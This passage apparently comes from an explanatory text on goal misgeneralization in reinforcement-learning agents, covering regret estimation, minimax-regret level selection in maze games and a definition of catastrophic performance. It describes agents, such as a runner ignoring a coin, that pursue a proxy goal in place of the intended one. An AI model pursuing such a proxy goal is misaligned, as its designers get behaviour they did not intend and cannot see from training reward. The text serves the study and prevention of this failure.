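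Mistaking impossible tasks for failed ones can ruin training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes an experiment in which a program chose the training levels where a mouse looking for cheese currently earned the least reward. In most settings, about 80% of the levels the program stored had no route to the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels, probably because they rarely received a reward to learn from.

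Regret is hard to compute because the best attainable return is usually unknown. In a small maze, a program can calculate that return by finding the shortest path. Elsewhere, researchers have to estimate it, for example with the critic.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, start from a fact about games without chance events. If the critic is accurate, then, ignoring discounting,

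best attainable return ≥ the largest value, over all steps t, of [reward collected before t + V̂(s_t)]

This holds because an agent could repeat its moves up to step t and then follow its usual policy. Subtracting the value at the start gives a lower bound on the regret. Their practical score averages a similar quantity over the episode, and it is large when the agent does much worse than the best outcome the critic had recently estimated. An older score averages only positive advantages, so it favors levels where the agent did better than expected. They point out that this fits poorly with regret, although it has worked reasonably well in practice.

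The inequality fails when the agent gets lucky. In the saw game, the estimate reaches 10 once the agent has cleared the saw, but the best attainable return from the start is 9.

An overconfident critic also makes the regret estimate wrong. When the coin is sealed off, the original critic's estimate still rises to 10 at the right-hand wall, which would imply a large regret when the true regret is zero. Because overestimates can give unsolvable levels high scores, Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This correction is sensible for capability failures but could be bad for goal misgeneralization. If an agent never touches the coin on the ledge, the correction discards the level that would have exposed its goal. The runner touches the coin by accident in one round in ten, which would usually be enough to keep the level.

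### Training on the levels with the most regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses regret to prevent goal misgeneralization as well as to detect it. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns substantially less true reward than is possible on that level. The ledge level is distinguishing, unlike a level with the coin at the right-hand end.

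Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops when the agent's average return is within 1% of the maximum. A policy that ignores the coin and heads for the right-hand end loses at most 1% of the maximum return, so ordinary training can end with that policy. More generally, the paper proves that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerated shortfall, some policy that perfectly pursues the proxy goal is good enough for training to stop.

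Minimax-regret training instead aims to make the agent's worst regret as small as possible. An adversary, a program that chooses training levels, searches for levels where the agent's regret is highest. The runner therefore gets more and more levels with the coin on a ledge, until it learns to fetch the coin.

The paper proves that if this training comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent's average return is within ε of the best on every mix of levels that the adversary could have chosen. A policy that observes the whole level could in principle play every level optimally, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. The agent's worst-case regret is therefore at most ε, and its regret on any mix available to the adversary can't exceed that. If the agent sees only part of the level, the guarantee can be weaker.

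The experiments tested the idea with PPO in three maze games. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and in the second, it is usually on a dish. The third is the game with keys and chests. The share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training set ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0% and 100%.

Agents trained on random levels misgeneralized until the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10% in the corner and chest games and about 1% in the dish game. At 1%, every regret-based method prevented misgeneralization in the corner game. The most advanced method, which made edited copies of high-regret levels and used the exact best return, prevented it in all three games at every share above zero. At zero, it had no distinguishing levels to copy, but a variant whose edits could create them still succeeded.

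In the dish game, when distinguishing levels were very rare, extending ordinary training to 1.5 billion steps did less to prevent misgeneralization than most regret-based methods did in 200 million steps.

In the chest game, the most advanced method did worse than ordinary training when the researchers replaced the exact best return for a level with the highest return the agent had ever earned there. Chests were scarce on the distinguishing levels, so agents seldom earned a high return there by chance. The estimated best return was then too low, and a level with high regret could appear to have low regret.

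The approach also assumes that designers can build distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on them. If the reward is wrong in those rare situations, minimax-regret training will concentrate on teaching the agent the wrong thing.

### How much harm, and which goal

Regret doesn't show whether an agent did any harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose comparing an agent's performance with two other reference points. The baseline value V_base is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value V_orth is what they would get from a very simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a Minecraft world filled with random blocks where their city used to be. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

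V ≤ η × V_orth + (1 − η) × V_base

In the grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase performs only slightly below the baseline.

The runner's regret is 8.5, but its return of 1 is still above the baseline of 0, which is the return with no agent in the game to collect coins. By this standard, it collects coins poorly but does more good than harm. The same regret would be far more serious in an agent that demolished something valuable on its way to the wall.

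Regret doesn't identify the goal either. It is 8.5 for the stuck agent too, and minimax-regret training might repair both agents without revealing which one had the wrong goal. To identify a goal, researchers need situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different behavior, such as the permeable wall that distinguished the goal of moving right from the goal of reaching the wall. Researchers can use the value head to help find candidates by changing one feature of a state at a time, as Naderi and colleagues did in Crafter, and seeing which changes affect the estimate.

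An agent's training history can also suggest candidates for its proxy goal. Brown and Young trained some of their maze agents to reach one object and then to reach a different one. After the second stage, the agents still preferred the first object's color and shape, even when the second object had neither. An agent's proxy goal may therefore come from a much earlier stage of training than the one its designers are examining.

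Rules of thumb about which features an agent will learn are less reliable. Shape generally influenced Brown and Young's agents more than color did. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.
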